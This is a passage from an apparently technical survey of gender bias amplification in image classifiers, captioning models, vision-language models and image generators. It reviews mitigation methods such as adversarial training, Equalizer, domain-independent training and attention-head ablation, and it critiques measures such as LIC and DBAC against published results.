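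Combining the critic with balanced data gave the lowest amplification, but it lowered F1 by 14.8 points on COCO and 9.7 on imSitu compared with ordinary training. Most of that loss came from deleting photographs to balance the data. Repeating photographs instead might keep the benefit and lose less F1, but Wang and colleagues didn't try it.

As in the other leakage tests, the attacker received more detailed information from the models than from the labels. The figures still allow comparison between models, but they don't measure how much less biased the models' yes-or-no answers became.

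### Whether a new critic can still find gender

The leakage figures in the table come from newly trained attackers, which after adversarial training still guessed gender correctly 64.92% of the time on COCO and 62.65% on imSitu. But 50% would be the wrong target, because the true object labels in COCO reveal gender 67.72% of the time. A model that listed every object perfectly would therefore leak more than the adversarially trained one does.

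Those attackers saw only the model's outputs. Attacking its internal features is a stricter test, and the clearest warning about those features comes from a study of text. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets while a critic tried to predict a demographic attribute of the writer. The critic's accuracy fell to about 50%, which looked like complete success. They then froze each network and trained a new attacker on its features, using the same design and data as the critic.

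| Task | Attribute | New attacker, no critic in training (%) | New attacker, critic in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Is the tweet positive or negative? | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |

For gender, adversarial training had removed less than two points of leakage. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger critics, higher values of $\lambda$ and several critics at once. These changes helped, but none removed all the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on adversarial training to remove all information about a sensitive attribute from a model.

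The formula suggests one reason why the critic's own accuracy is misleading. A critic that is confidently wrong has a higher error than one that guesses, so the model can lower its loss by changing how its features encode gender, without removing the gender information. The original critic then predicts gender poorly, but a new critic trained on the changed features can learn to predict it.

Adversarial training also leaves some of the targeted information in image models. Zeyu Wang and colleagues applied it to the dataset in which colour stood in for gender, and a new classifier could still tell colour from greyscale pictures 78.2% of the time, down from 99.0%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found that a simple classifier recovered a considerable amount of the information that adversarial training was meant to suppress. The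 method can also be hard to run. *BLIND* (2022), which is about text models, reports that the method was "highly unstable and impractical".

Anyone who uses adversarial training should therefore test for remaining gender information by freezing the finished model and training new classifiers on its features, and ignore the original critic's accuracy. Even if the new classifiers can predict gender, the model may not use it to predict objects. Gender-to-task amplification is the better test of whether it does.

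### Teaching a captioning model when to name gender

A critic makes little sense for a model that is supposed to write "man" or "woman". In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) wanted such a model to base those words on the person rather than the snowboard. They added two penalties to the ordinary training of their captioning model, Equalizer, which apply wherever the human caption says "man" or "woman".

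The first, the appearance confusion loss, uses a copy $I'$ of the photograph in which a flat patch of average colour covers the person:

$$\left|\,p(\text{woman}\mid I')-p(\text{man}\mid I')\,\right|$$

This is zero when the model considers both words equally likely, as it should when it can't see the person. The second, the confident loss, uses the original photograph $I$. If the human caption says "woman", the penalty is

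$$\frac{p(\text{man}\mid I)}{p(\text{woman}\mid I)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a man, the two words swap places. Suppose the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3. The penalty is 0.4 if the caption says "woman" and 2.5 if it says "man". The probability of "person" doesn't enter the formula, so the model can still choose a neutral word when it is unsure.

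Burns and colleagues tested Equalizer on two sets of COCO photographs, one with about three photographs of men for every photograph of a woman and the other with 500 of each. They counted a caption as an error if it named the wrong gender. The ratio gap is the difference between a model's ratio of captions about women to captions about men and the same ratio in the human-written captions.

| Model | Error, original skew (%) | Error, even split (%) | Ratio gap, even split |
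|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.83 | 19.30 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary training on resampled data | 12.85 | 18.30 | 0.47 |
| Confusion loss only | 9.62 | 13.90 | 0.40 |
| Confident loss only | 7.57 | 10.10 | 0.26 |
| Equalizer (both) | 7.02 | 8.10 | 0.13 |

On the photographs with the original skew, the ratio gap fell from 0.15 to 0.03. Most of this reduction came from the confident loss. The confusion loss only partly achieved its aim, since Equalizer still wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman" when the test photographs hid the person.

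The errors fell partly because the model output "person" more often. The next table shows the percentage of each outcome for the photographs with the original skew.

| Model | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

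Neutral wording can't explain all of the improvement for women. Among captions of women that specified a gender, the share with the wrong gender fell from 42% to 18%. For men, Equalizer replaced many correct uses of "man" with neutral words. Whether this is a loss depends on the application, but it probably contributed to the small drop in METEOR, a standard score for caption quality, from 25.2 to 24.3.

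Equalizer also appears to make the model base gendered words on the person in the photograph more often. Burns and colleagues covered small squares of each photograph in turn to find the one that most affected the gendered word. For "man", that square was on the person 40.4% of the time with ordinary training and 51.1% with Equalizer, so it was still elsewhere in almost half of the cases.

The results for single objects are less consistent. In photographs with umbrellas, which mostly show women, the error rate fell from 30.3% to 17.6%, but the ratio gap rose from 1.07 to 2.34. This may be because Equalizer labeled many of the men "person", which left few captions about men in the ratio's denominator.

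### The side effect of naming gender better

Equalizer targets task-to-gender amplification, where the surroundings distort the gendered word. *Directional Bias Amplification* examined Equalizer's captions for the opposite effect and found examples where the model corrected the gender but made new, stereotyped mistakes about the rest of the scene. In one example, the ordinary model described a man in front of a market selling bananas, while Equalizer described a woman in a red dress holding an umbrella. In another, the ordinary model described a man and a baby elephant standing in water, while Equalizer described a woman in a bikini.

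Wang and Russakovsky say that gender-to-task amplification increased for certain objects. They show a handful of chosen captions and no overall figure, so we know that this happens but not how often.

This plausibly happens regularly, because a captioning model writes one word at a time. Once it has written "woman", words that often followed "woman" in the training captions become more likely. Burns and colleagues hoped that training on photographs with the person covered would teach the model to name objects without relying on gender. But during training the model also receives the earlier words of the human caption, including "woman", so it can still learn the association from the text.

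Writing "person" in every caption would remove task-to-gender amplification, but it wouldn't necessarily correct the object predictions, because the model could still predict an umbrella based on the person's apparent gender. Anyone who trains a model to name gender more accurately should measure amplification in both directions before and after training.

### A separate classifier for each gender

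Adversarial training tries to make the model blind to gender. Zeyu Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach and used the gender labels openly during training. In their method, domain-independent training, all photographs pass through one shared network, but the last step has a separate classifier for each gender. A photograph of a woman updates only the women's classifier and the shared network. For a new photograph, the model adds up the scores from both classifiers and chooses the activity with the highest total:

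$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_d s(y,d,x)$$

Here $s(y,d,x)$ is the score that the classifier for gender $d$ gives to activity $y$ in photograph $x$.

Suppose 60% of the women and 30% of the men in the training photographs are cooking. An ordinary model can predict cooking more accurately by recognising women. Recognising women doesn't help the women's classifier, because it is trained only on women. Cooking is more common among the women, so their classifier still learns a higher starting score for it than the men's classifier does. But both classifiers contribute to the score of every new photograph, so the starting score is the same for men and women. Using the finished model doesn't require knowing or predicting anyone's gender.

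The table compares this method with others on the small pictures where colour stood in for gender, and on recognising 34 attributes, such as smiling, in CelebA's photographs of celebrities. Precision on CelebA is mean average precision, weighted so that men and women count equally for each attribute. The measure of amplification on CelebA is similar to the 2017 measure, but uses people's labelled gender.

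| Training | Colour test: accuracy (%) | Colour test: bias | CelebA: precision | CelebA: amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 0.074 | 74.7 | 0.010 |
| Repeating rare examples | 89.1 | 0.066 | 77.6 | −0.061 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 0.101 | 71.9 | 0.019 |
| Domain-independent | 92.0 | 0.004 | 76.3 | −0.035 |

Domain-independent training almost eliminated the bias in the colour test, but only when the researchers added the two classifiers' scores. When they used only the classifier that matched each picture's type, accuracy was 88.9% and the bias was 0.069, hardly better than ordinary training.

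Repeating rare examples did better on the faces. Zeyu Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large dataset and to the moderate skew, which averaged 80%. Repetition failed when the groups looked very different and one was rare. When pictures from another collection replaced the greyscale ones in the test, repetition lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6%, while domain-independent training raised it to 83.5%. Separate classifiers also helped most where the skew was strongest. They improved recognition of 24 of the 34 facial attributes, including every one where at least 80% of the examples belonged to one gender. Each classifier learns from only part of the data, and for mildly skewed attributes the harm from having less data outweighs the benefit of separation.

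The negative amplification scores mean that the remaining mistakes make the attributes look more evenly spread between men and women than they are.

Adversarial training was the worst method on both tests, although it had done well in Tianlu Wang and colleagues' experiments. One explanation is that the features that reveal the group are also useful for the task. Zeyu Wang and colleagues trained a network only on colour pictures, so it had no reason to learn the difference between colour and greyscale, yet its features still separated the two with 82% accuracy. Forcing a network to discard such features can damage its ability to recognise objects. The two studies also used different measures and training schedules, so these results don't show that adversarial training always fails, but they do show that its gains on COCO and imSitu don't carry over to every task.

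### Removing weak features

Leino and colleagues repair models that give too much weight to many weak clues, without training them further. They treat the inputs to the last layer as features and calculate each feature's influence, or how strongly the final score responds to it on average. They keep the $\alpha$ features that push hardest toward one answer and the $\beta$ features that push hardest toward the other, and set the weights of the rest to zero. They try different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and choose the pair that gives the least bias without increasing the error on the training data.

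Keeping only the strong features almost eliminated the over-prediction of "attractive" on CelebA. A simpler rule, which evened out the number of features that favoured each answer, had no effect there. In a network that distinguished birds from frogs, keeping only the strong features cut over-prediction from 1.8 points to 0.4 and raised accuracy from 93.0% to 94.0%. On a colon dataset, however, it only cut over-prediction from 23.1 points to 22.6.

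None of these tests measured a link between gender and a label. To use the method on gender bias, a developer would have to search for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ using a measure such as gender-to-task amplification instead of over-prediction. The change is easy, but Leino and colleagues didn't test it.

### Model size, regularisation and stopping time

Developers already choose a model's size, how strongly to regularise it and when to stop training, so adjusting these choices requires no new method. But there is generally no right direction to adjust them in, since Melissa Hall and colleagues found more amplification at both extremes of model size and weight decay.

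Other penalties are just as unpredictable. Leino and colleagues tried $\ell_1$ regularisation, which pushes small weights to exactly zero and so might remove weak features. It reduced over-prediction from 47.3 points to 28.1 on a prostate dataset but increased it from 23.1 to 35.5 on the colon dataset.

As a rule of thumb, very short and very long training are both risky, because a model may overuse weak features early on and become overconfident later. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) found that when training data are scarce, bias gets worse and methods for reducing it lose much of their effect.

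A developer can try several settings and stopping points, then choose the model with the least amplification among those within, say, half a point of the best accuracy. But the lowest of many noisy scores is low partly by luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true amplification of 0.012, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0035. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 0.0055 on average, so the chosen setting will seem to have halved the bias. The developer therefore needs to train several new models with the chosen setting and test them on photographs that weren't used to choose it.

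### Editing parts of a vision-language model

Few developers can retrain a large model that handles images and text, so researchers have recently looked for the parts that carry gender associations and changed only those. Many versions of CLIP suit this approach because they represent an image as a sum that includes a contribution from each attention head, a small unit that combines information from different parts of the image. Researchers can cancel a head's influence by replacing its contribution with its average over all the images, a technique called mean ablation.

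*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) cancelled the attention heads that mattered more when the model got a picture that goes against its stereotypes wrong than when it got one right. In other heads, it strengthened the features that distinguish one occupation from another. The test images were artificial pictures of women and men in 177 occupations, 25 of which were used to choose the heads. The table gives the average difference in accuracy between pictures of men and of women, in percentage points.

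| CLIP version | Ten worst occupations | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (smallest) | 74.0 → 10.0 | 16.3 → 9.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.7 → 18.0 | 12.9 → 9.8 |
| ViT-H/14 (largest) | 67.7 → 27.4 | 15.2 → 10.1 |

The reductions for the ten worst occupations are large, but most occupations changed far less. Judging by the averages, the gap for the others on ViT-L/14 fell only from about 10 points to just over 9. An older method that adjusts the text side of CLIP left slightly smaller overall gaps on the two larger versions, at 9.2 and 9.4 points.

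Yeo and colleagues also cancelled the same heads, without strengthening any others, when searching real photographs of faces for descriptions such as an "evil" person or a "smart" person. In the smallest version, the more common gender's share of the top 1,000 results fell from the equivalent of about 68% to 59%. In ViT-L/14 it fell only from about 68% to 65%.

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) compared each attention head's contribution with text describing genders and occupations, and identified four of the 384 heads as carrying gender information. They tested the model on 25,416 real photographs of people in 42 occupations. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the model's answers for people in an occupation don't depend on gender and 1 when they depend on it completely. Cancelling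 the four heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Cancelling four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381.

Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one that gave the lowest bias on the same photographs used for the comparison. The random heads were not tuned this way, so the comparison favours the chosen heads. But the drop in bias is about nine times the typical variation between random sets, so the tuning is unlikely to explain it.

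The effect was much larger for doctors. The original model labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses and only 13.4% as doctors. With the four heads cancelled, it labelled 55.3% as nurses and 29.6% as doctors, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the improvement. The results for men hardly changed. However, accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points because the same heads had helped the model recognise nurses. Cancelling that single last-layer head also slightly increased age bias among security guards. Yasser and colleagues present the technique as a diagnosis rather than a remedy, which fits these results.

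It needs checking even as a diagnosis. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhipeng Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They asked whether a photograph showed, for example, a female nurse, and replaced the activity in one layer with the activity from the same question about a male nurse. The more the answer changed, the more sensitive that layer was to the gendered word. They then weakened six layers of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, to test whether the most sensitive layers were the best places to reduce bias.

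A layer's sensitivity was a poor guide to the effect of weakening it. The correlation between the two was 0.33, and weakening the second most sensitive layer changed almost nothing. But with only six layers, the true correlation could be anything from about −0.66 to 0.90, so this experiment can't rule out a strong relationship. The size of each effect is also hard to interpret, because the paper counts a rise in its bias score as a reduction in bias. As Zhipeng Zhao and colleagues point out, a model with weakened vision layers may answer "no" more often simply because it detects less in the image. An edit to a model's internals therefore needs the same tests as any other remedy, including accuracy for each occupation and gender, and a check on attributes such as age that the edit wasn't meant to change.

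## Checking captioning systems, vision-language models and image generators

The 2017 measure needs a fixed list of activities or objects and a count of how often each appears with men and with women in the training data. Both may be missing for a system that writes sentences or makes pictures. A captioning model can describe the same scene as "a woman is cooking" or "a woman is making dinner", and a simple word count would treat these as two different activities. It would also treat "a man is cooking" and "a man is not cooking" as the same activity. An image generator produces no labels, so someone has to label the people in its pictures.

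The training data are often the bigger obstacle. Many companies don't publish their training data, and even with a public dataset of billions of captioned images, whoever runs the check has to decide which ones count as pictures of engineers. They therefore have to choose a figure to compare the output with, and the meaning of the result depends on that choice.

| Comparison figure | What a more skewed output means |
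|---|---|
| Gender ratios in the training data | The model amplifies bias |
| Labour statistics | The data and the model together exaggerate the real skew, but the model may not have amplified anything |
| An even split | The output is biased, whether or not the data are |
| The same model with another prompt or setting | The prompt or setting increases the bias |

### Leakage in captions

Captioning models trained on COCO are the easiest case, because their training captions are public. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, adapted leakage to whole sentences. Their measure, LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), tests whether a classifier can guess a person's gender from a caption that no longer mentions it:

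1. Replace gender words such as "woman" with a placeholder, in both the human captions and the model's.
2. In the human captions, replace every word that the model never uses with a marker for an unknown word. People use a wider vocabulary than models do, and the extra words would give the classifier more clues.
3. Train one classifier on the human captions and another on the model's captions.
4. Score each classifier on held-out captions. A correct guess earns the classifier's confidence in it, and a wrong guess earns zero.
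5. Subtract the score for the human captions from the score for the model's.

The score in step 4 is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,c_i$$

where $N$ is the number of captions, $s_i$ is the classifier's confidence in its guess, and $c_i$ is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a classifier makes three correct guesses with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and one wrong guess, it scores 2.3/4, or 57.5 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. A classifier that has learned nothing should be right half of the time with 50% confidence, which gives 25.

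Hirota and colleagues tested nine captioning models on COCO photographs labelled by hand for gender, with equal numbers of men and women. The classifier needs a sentence encoder, which turns a caption into a list of numbers. They tried an LSTM, a small network that reads one word at a time, and two versions of BERT, a larger language model. They fine-tuned one BERT on the captions and left the other unchanged. The last column gives the 2017 measure in percentage points, calculated with the 1,000 most common words in the captions instead of activities.

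| Captioning model | LIC, LSTM | LIC, fine-tuned BERT | LIC, unchanged BERT | 2017 measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 3.7 | −0.8 | 1.9 | 4.25 |
| SAT | 5.1 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.14 |
| FC | 8.6 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 4.01 |
| Att2in | 7.6 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 0.32 |
| UpDn | 9.0 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 2.78 |
| Transformer | 8.7 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 1.22 |
| OSCAR | 9.2 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 1.52 |
| NIC+ | 7.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 6.07 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 11.8 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 5.08 |

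With the LSTM, every model amplified bias, and the one trained with the Equalizer to name gender more accurately amplified it most. The 2017 measure is also positive for every model but ranks them very differently. Att2in scores lowest on it, while NIC has the lowest LIC.

This is the closest thing to a repeat of the 2017 measurement on later systems, but the newest model it covers, OSCAR, dates from 2020. The 2025 and 2026 studies described below use other measures, so they don't show whether current models would reproduce the 2017 result.

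### How much the sentence encoder matters

Hirota and colleagues conclude that LIC is robust to the choice of encoder, because NIC always scores lowest and the Equalizer highest. Although the ranking is fairly stable, the amount of amplification varies with the encoder. Switching encoders lowers SAT's score from 5.1 to 0.3 and changes the sign of NIC's.

*A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* makes a stronger version of this objection. It calculated LIC for 13 captioning models using six encoders trained from scratch, and every model scored above zero with at least one encoder and below zero with at least one other. The Equalizer's score ranged from −4.6 to 4.1.

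Some of this instability probably comes from classifiers that failed to learn. With two of the six encoders, every model scored within 0.3 points of zero, as would happen if the classifier couldn't predict gender from either set of captions. It is worth checking that the classifier does better than chance on the human captions before subtracting anything.

LIC also rises with the classifier's confidence, a problem that neither paper discusses. A classifier that guesses at random but is 90% sure each time scores 45, not 25. With the LSTM, the nine models' captions scored between 43 and 51, so the distance from 25 is not a reliable measure of how biased they are. Subtracting the score for the human captions solves this only if the classifiers for the human and model captions are equally overconfident. Reporting their plain accuracy as well would reveal any difference.

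The same caution applies to the paper's claim about where the bias comes from. Hirota and colleagues hid parts of the photographs from OSCAR and scored its new captions:

| Hidden from OSCAR | Score of its captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5 |
| The object most closely linked to gender | 46.2 |
| The person | 39.7 |
| Both | 39.0 |

They conclude that the language part of the model must be a major source of bias because 39.0 is still far above 25, but the human captions scored 39.3. Hiding the person removed nearly all of the excess over the human captions, so the amplification seems to depend on seeing the person. The remaining bias is about the same as in the model's training captions.

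### Separating the two directions

Suppose a model writes "a woman is holding a knife" too often. It may write "woman" because it saw a knife, or "knife" because it saw a woman, and LIC can't distinguish the two. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* proposes a measure that can, called Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning (DBAC). For gender-to-task amplification, it works as follows:

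1. Replace the gender words with a placeholder, as in LIC.
2. Replace each human word that the model never uses with the closest word that it does use, such as "chair" for "seat". If no word is close enough, use the unknown marker.
3. Train a classifier on each set of captions to guess gender, and measure how well it does. Call this $Q$.
4. Multiply $Q$ by $P(t)/P(g)$, where $P(t)$ is how often the object word $t$ appears in those captions and $P(g)$ is the share of photographs that show gender $g$. Call the result $\omega$.
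5. Compare $\omega$ for the model's captions ($\omega_M$) with $\omega$ for the human captions ($\omega_H$):

$$\text{DBAC}=\frac{\omega_M-\omega_H}{\omega_M+\omega_H}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and the paper multiplies it by 100. Step 4 is needed because the classifier predicts gender from the caption, while gender-to-task amplification starts from gender. Bayes' theorem approximately converts one into the other. For task-to-gender amplification, the method hides the object words and the classifier predicts the object from the rest of the caption, including the gender word.

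Step 2 keeps clues that LIC discards. If a model never uses "tire" or "diaper", LIC turns "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" into the same phrase. Using the closest words instead raised LIC's score for the human captions by about 4% to 6% on average. LIC's original rule therefore understates the bias in the human captions, which makes amplification look larger.

Measures that use whole sentences can also detect differences in wording that label counts miss. The paper demonstrated this with human captions about beds, frisbees and umbrellas. Each object was mentioned equally often with men and women, and only the verbs differed. In the captions about beds, for example, more of the men were lying and more of the women were sitting. Two measures based on labels found no bias however uneven the verbs became, while the accuracy of DBAC's classifier rose from 64% with a 30 to 20 split to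 89% with a 45 to 5 split.

However, step 4 can give a model a positive score just because it mentions an object more often than people do. Suppose guitars appear in 2% of the human captions and 3% of the model's, and $Q$ is the same for both. The score is $(3-2)/(3+2)$, or 0.2, which counts as amplification even if the model mentions guitars more often for men and women alike. A model that names objects less often than people do likewise gets a negative score. All 13 models scored below zero for gender-to-task amplification, from −9 to −76. The paper concludes that they all became fairer at predicting objects, but part of the result may reflect only how often they mention objects.

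In the other direction, eight of the 13 models scored above zero, including NIC at 27 and OSCAR at 11. The paper concludes that captioning models mainly need to get better at predicting gender in images with particular objects. Three of the other five models, BakLLaVA, LLaVA and Florence, didn't learn from COCO's captions, so comparing them with those captions measures a difference in bias, not amplification. The count of eight is uncertain because the scores for BLIP and Att2In change sign between two of the paper's tables.

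The best evidence for DBAC comes from masking the people in images, as Wang and Russakovsky had done for fixed labels. The captioning model BLIP then has to rely more on the surroundings to choose a gender word, so task-to-gender amplification should rise. As the masks grew larger, DBAC rose steadily from 10 to 33, while LIC went from 11 to 9, back to 11 and then almost to zero. The older directional measure also rose steadily, so this test is stronger evidence for separating the directions than for needing a new measure. In a similar test with race instead of gender, only DBAC rose steadily.

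The paper also presents DBAC as safe to use with any encoder, because its scores varied 84% less than LIC's across the encoders trained from scratch. That figure is misleading because the paper measures variation by dividing the spread of the scores by their average, and LIC's averages are often close to zero, which makes the result very large. For OSCAR, LIC's scores had a range of about 5 points and an average of −0.06, while DBAC's had a range of about 6 and an average of 12.

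DBAC's sign can also depend on the encoder. For six of the 13 models, the sign differed between the encoders trained from scratch and four pre-trained ones. Florence scored between −19 and −6 with the encoders trained from scratch, and between 8 and 12 with the pre-trained ones. With either measure, a result is much more convincing if several encoders give it the same sign.

### Guessing gender from unclear pictures

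Vision-language models can answer questions about a picture as well as describe it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested four of them on pictures of people whose gender was unclear. The models mostly described the people neutrally but guessed "male" when pressed to give a gender. LLaVA, however, described 80% of delivery drivers and 57% of cleaners as men without being asked about gender. The table shows how often each model guessed "male" for six of the 15 occupations, with 60 pictures per occupation.

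| Occupation | Women among US workers (%) | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-v1.6 | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 7.0 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Scientist | 49.4 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Cleaner | 86.4 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The bias in these answers is mostly a general lean toward "male" when a picture is unclear, rather than an exaggeration of each occupation's skew. Women make up 86% of cleaners in US labour statistics but only 2% in the answers, and the 2017 formula, with those statistics as the comparison, would count this as a huge reduction in bias. The study doesn't compare the lean with the models' training data, so it measures bias and not amplification. Because the models were forced to choose, their answers also don't show how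 strong the lean is.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked inside the models. They projected the internal numbers for each image patch into the model's word space and checked whether the 20 nearest words from a list of gendered words were mostly male or female. For florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers, the middle layers leaned female, but the lean shrank or reversed in the last layers. Qwen2-VL showed a milder version of this pattern before it was trained to follow instructions, so that training can't be the original cause.

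Neutral captions don't guarantee that a model's internal numbers are neutral, which matters for anyone who uses those numbers directly, for instance to rank images in a search. However, the evidence about the layers depends on the projection, and the study didn't test how much another projection would change it.

### Example captions in the prompt

People often show a vision-language model a few captioned pictures before asking it to caption a new one. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested whether the gender of the people in those examples affects the model's mistakes. (This is Tong Xiang, not Alice Xiang, who led the 2025 collection of photographs with self-reported pronouns.) They tested six models with up to eight examples and subtracted the error rate for women from the error rate for men, so a negative number means a higher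 error rate for women.

The effect was largest when the model had to choose between "his" and "her", as in "the doctor and his/her stethoscope". MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored −27.5 percentage points without examples and +27.2 with eight examples that all showed women, so the bias reversed but stayed about as large. Examples of one gender mainly increased errors about the other. On a version of the task with two people in each picture, Qwen-VL made errors on 85.5% of the women after examples that showed only men, and on 9.7% after examples that showed only women.

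In ordinary captions the shifts were usually in the same direction but much smaller. Phi-3.5-vision went from −0.1 points with no examples to −1.9 with eight examples of men and +2.1 with eight of women. Unlike the pronoun test, which forces a choice, captions allow a model to write "person", which counts as correct. The examples made little difference when three of the models answered questions about pictures, with the gap varying by at most 1.8 points between kinds of example.

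Xiang and colleagues also tried selecting the examples most similar to each new picture, a common way to improve captions. Their pool contained 538 pictures of men and 267 of women, so most of the selected examples showed men. Phi-3.5-vision's captions were then about as biased as when all the examples showed men. Balancing the pool helped only partly, because the most similar pictures could still be mostly of one gender. A standard score of how well a caption matches its picture barely changed in any of these tests, so a developer who checks only caption quality would miss the change in bias.

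Replacing the example photographs with generated pictures reduced the gap for most models, though by less than one point. It also reduced how often most models' captions mentioned gender. This more neutral wording can't fully explain the smaller gap, because Xiang and colleagues found it among captions that did mention gender.

The study always compares a model with the same model given different examples, so it shows that a prompt can create or reverse a bias, but not whether a model amplifies the bias in its training data.

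### Thirteen image generators and the labour market

Researchers usually can't count the training data for commercial image generators, so they often compare the generated pictures with labour statistics. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 13 generators the same 75 prompts: 25 for jobs people associate with men, 25 for jobs they associate with women and 25 for neutral jobs. No prompt mentioned gender. An automated judge labelled whether each picture showed a man, and its labels matched a human rater's on 135 of 140 pictures. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software.

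For each of the first two groups of jobs, he measured how much further the pictures were from an even split than the labour force is:

$$100\left(\frac{p_{\text{pictures}}-0.5}{p_{\text{labour}}-0.5}-1\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of men. The final score is the average of the two groups, so +20 means the pictures are on average 20% further from an even split. The table shows six of the generators.

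| | Men in male-typed jobs (%) | Men in female-typed jobs (%) | Men in neutral jobs (%) | Score, US statistics | Score, global statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour force | 81.1 | 17.0 | 49.8 | – | – |
| Global labour force | 84.5 | 19.7 | 52.8 | – | – |
| Gen-4 | 96 | 4 | 40 | +43.8 | +42.6 |
| GPT Image 1 | 96 | 16 | 88 | +25.6 | +22.8 |
| Recraft V3 | 100 | 24 | 96 | +19.9 | +15.4 |
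| Imagen 4 Fast | 88 | 24 | 60 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Titan Image Generator v2 | 75 | 20 | 60 | −14.3 | −14.2 |
| Nova Canvas | 64 | 37.5 | 44 | −58.5 | −59.1 |

The same Imagen 4 Fast pictures exaggerate the skew when compared with one set of statistics and reduce it when compared with the other. They show 88% men in male-typed jobs, which is 38 points from an even split, and 24% men in female-typed jobs, which is 26 points away.

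| Comparison | Male-typed jobs | Female-typed jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 38/31.1, or +22.3% | 26/33.0, or −21.1% | +0.6% |
| Global | 38/34.5, or +10.1% | 26/30.3, or −14.1% | −2.0% |

Neither average describes this model well, because it draws too many men in both kinds of job compared with the US labour force. This exaggerates the skew in mostly male jobs and reduces it in mostly female ones. The averages are also too close to zero to interpret, since each group has only 25 pictures and one more or one fewer man changes the score by about six points.

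Contreras concludes that the generators amplify occupational stereotypes, but this is clear only for male-typed jobs, where 93.0% of the pictures showed men. In female-typed jobs the figure was 22.5%, which Contreras describes as fewer men than in the labour force, although the paper's own tables put the US figure at 17.0%. In neutral jobs, 68.3% of the pictures showed men, while 49.8% of US workers were men. Together, the 13 models drew too many men in all three job groups, much as the 2017 COCO model answered "man" too often.

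Some models behaved differently. Gen-4 exaggerated the skew in both directions, although it drew the fewest men overall. Nova Canvas reduced the skew in both directions. This may be because Amazon changes prompts or filters pictures, but Contreras could not check. Titan's score is less reliable because the model refused nine prompts for male-typed jobs, mostly ones about people in authority.

None of these scores measures whether a model amplifies the bias in its training data. Gen-4 might have been trained on pictures even more skewed than the ones it produces, and Nova Canvas might have been trained on an evenly split set.

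### Which training images to compare with

Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION, a public dataset, so researchers can directly compare the gender bias in generated images with the bias in the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that the measured amplification still depends heavily on which training images one chooses for the comparison.

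They generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then took 500 training images per occupation whose captions named it, and used CLIP to label gender in both sets. Their measure for each occupation is

$$|G-50|-|T-50|$$

where $G$ and $T$ are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. If the model draws 10% women as engineers and the training images show 25%, amplification is $40-25$, or 15 points.

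The average over all occupations was 12.6 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But unlike the prompts, about 60% of the training captions revealed the person's gender, and they did so more often when that gender was unusual for the occupation. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The captions most like the prompts are those with no gender words, and women are therefore rarer among the mechanics in those images than among mechanics in the training images as a whole.

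Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-matched captions:

| Training images | Prompts | Mean amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions without gender words | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
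| Any caption that names the occupation | The training captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Captions without gender words | The training captions themselves | 2.05 |

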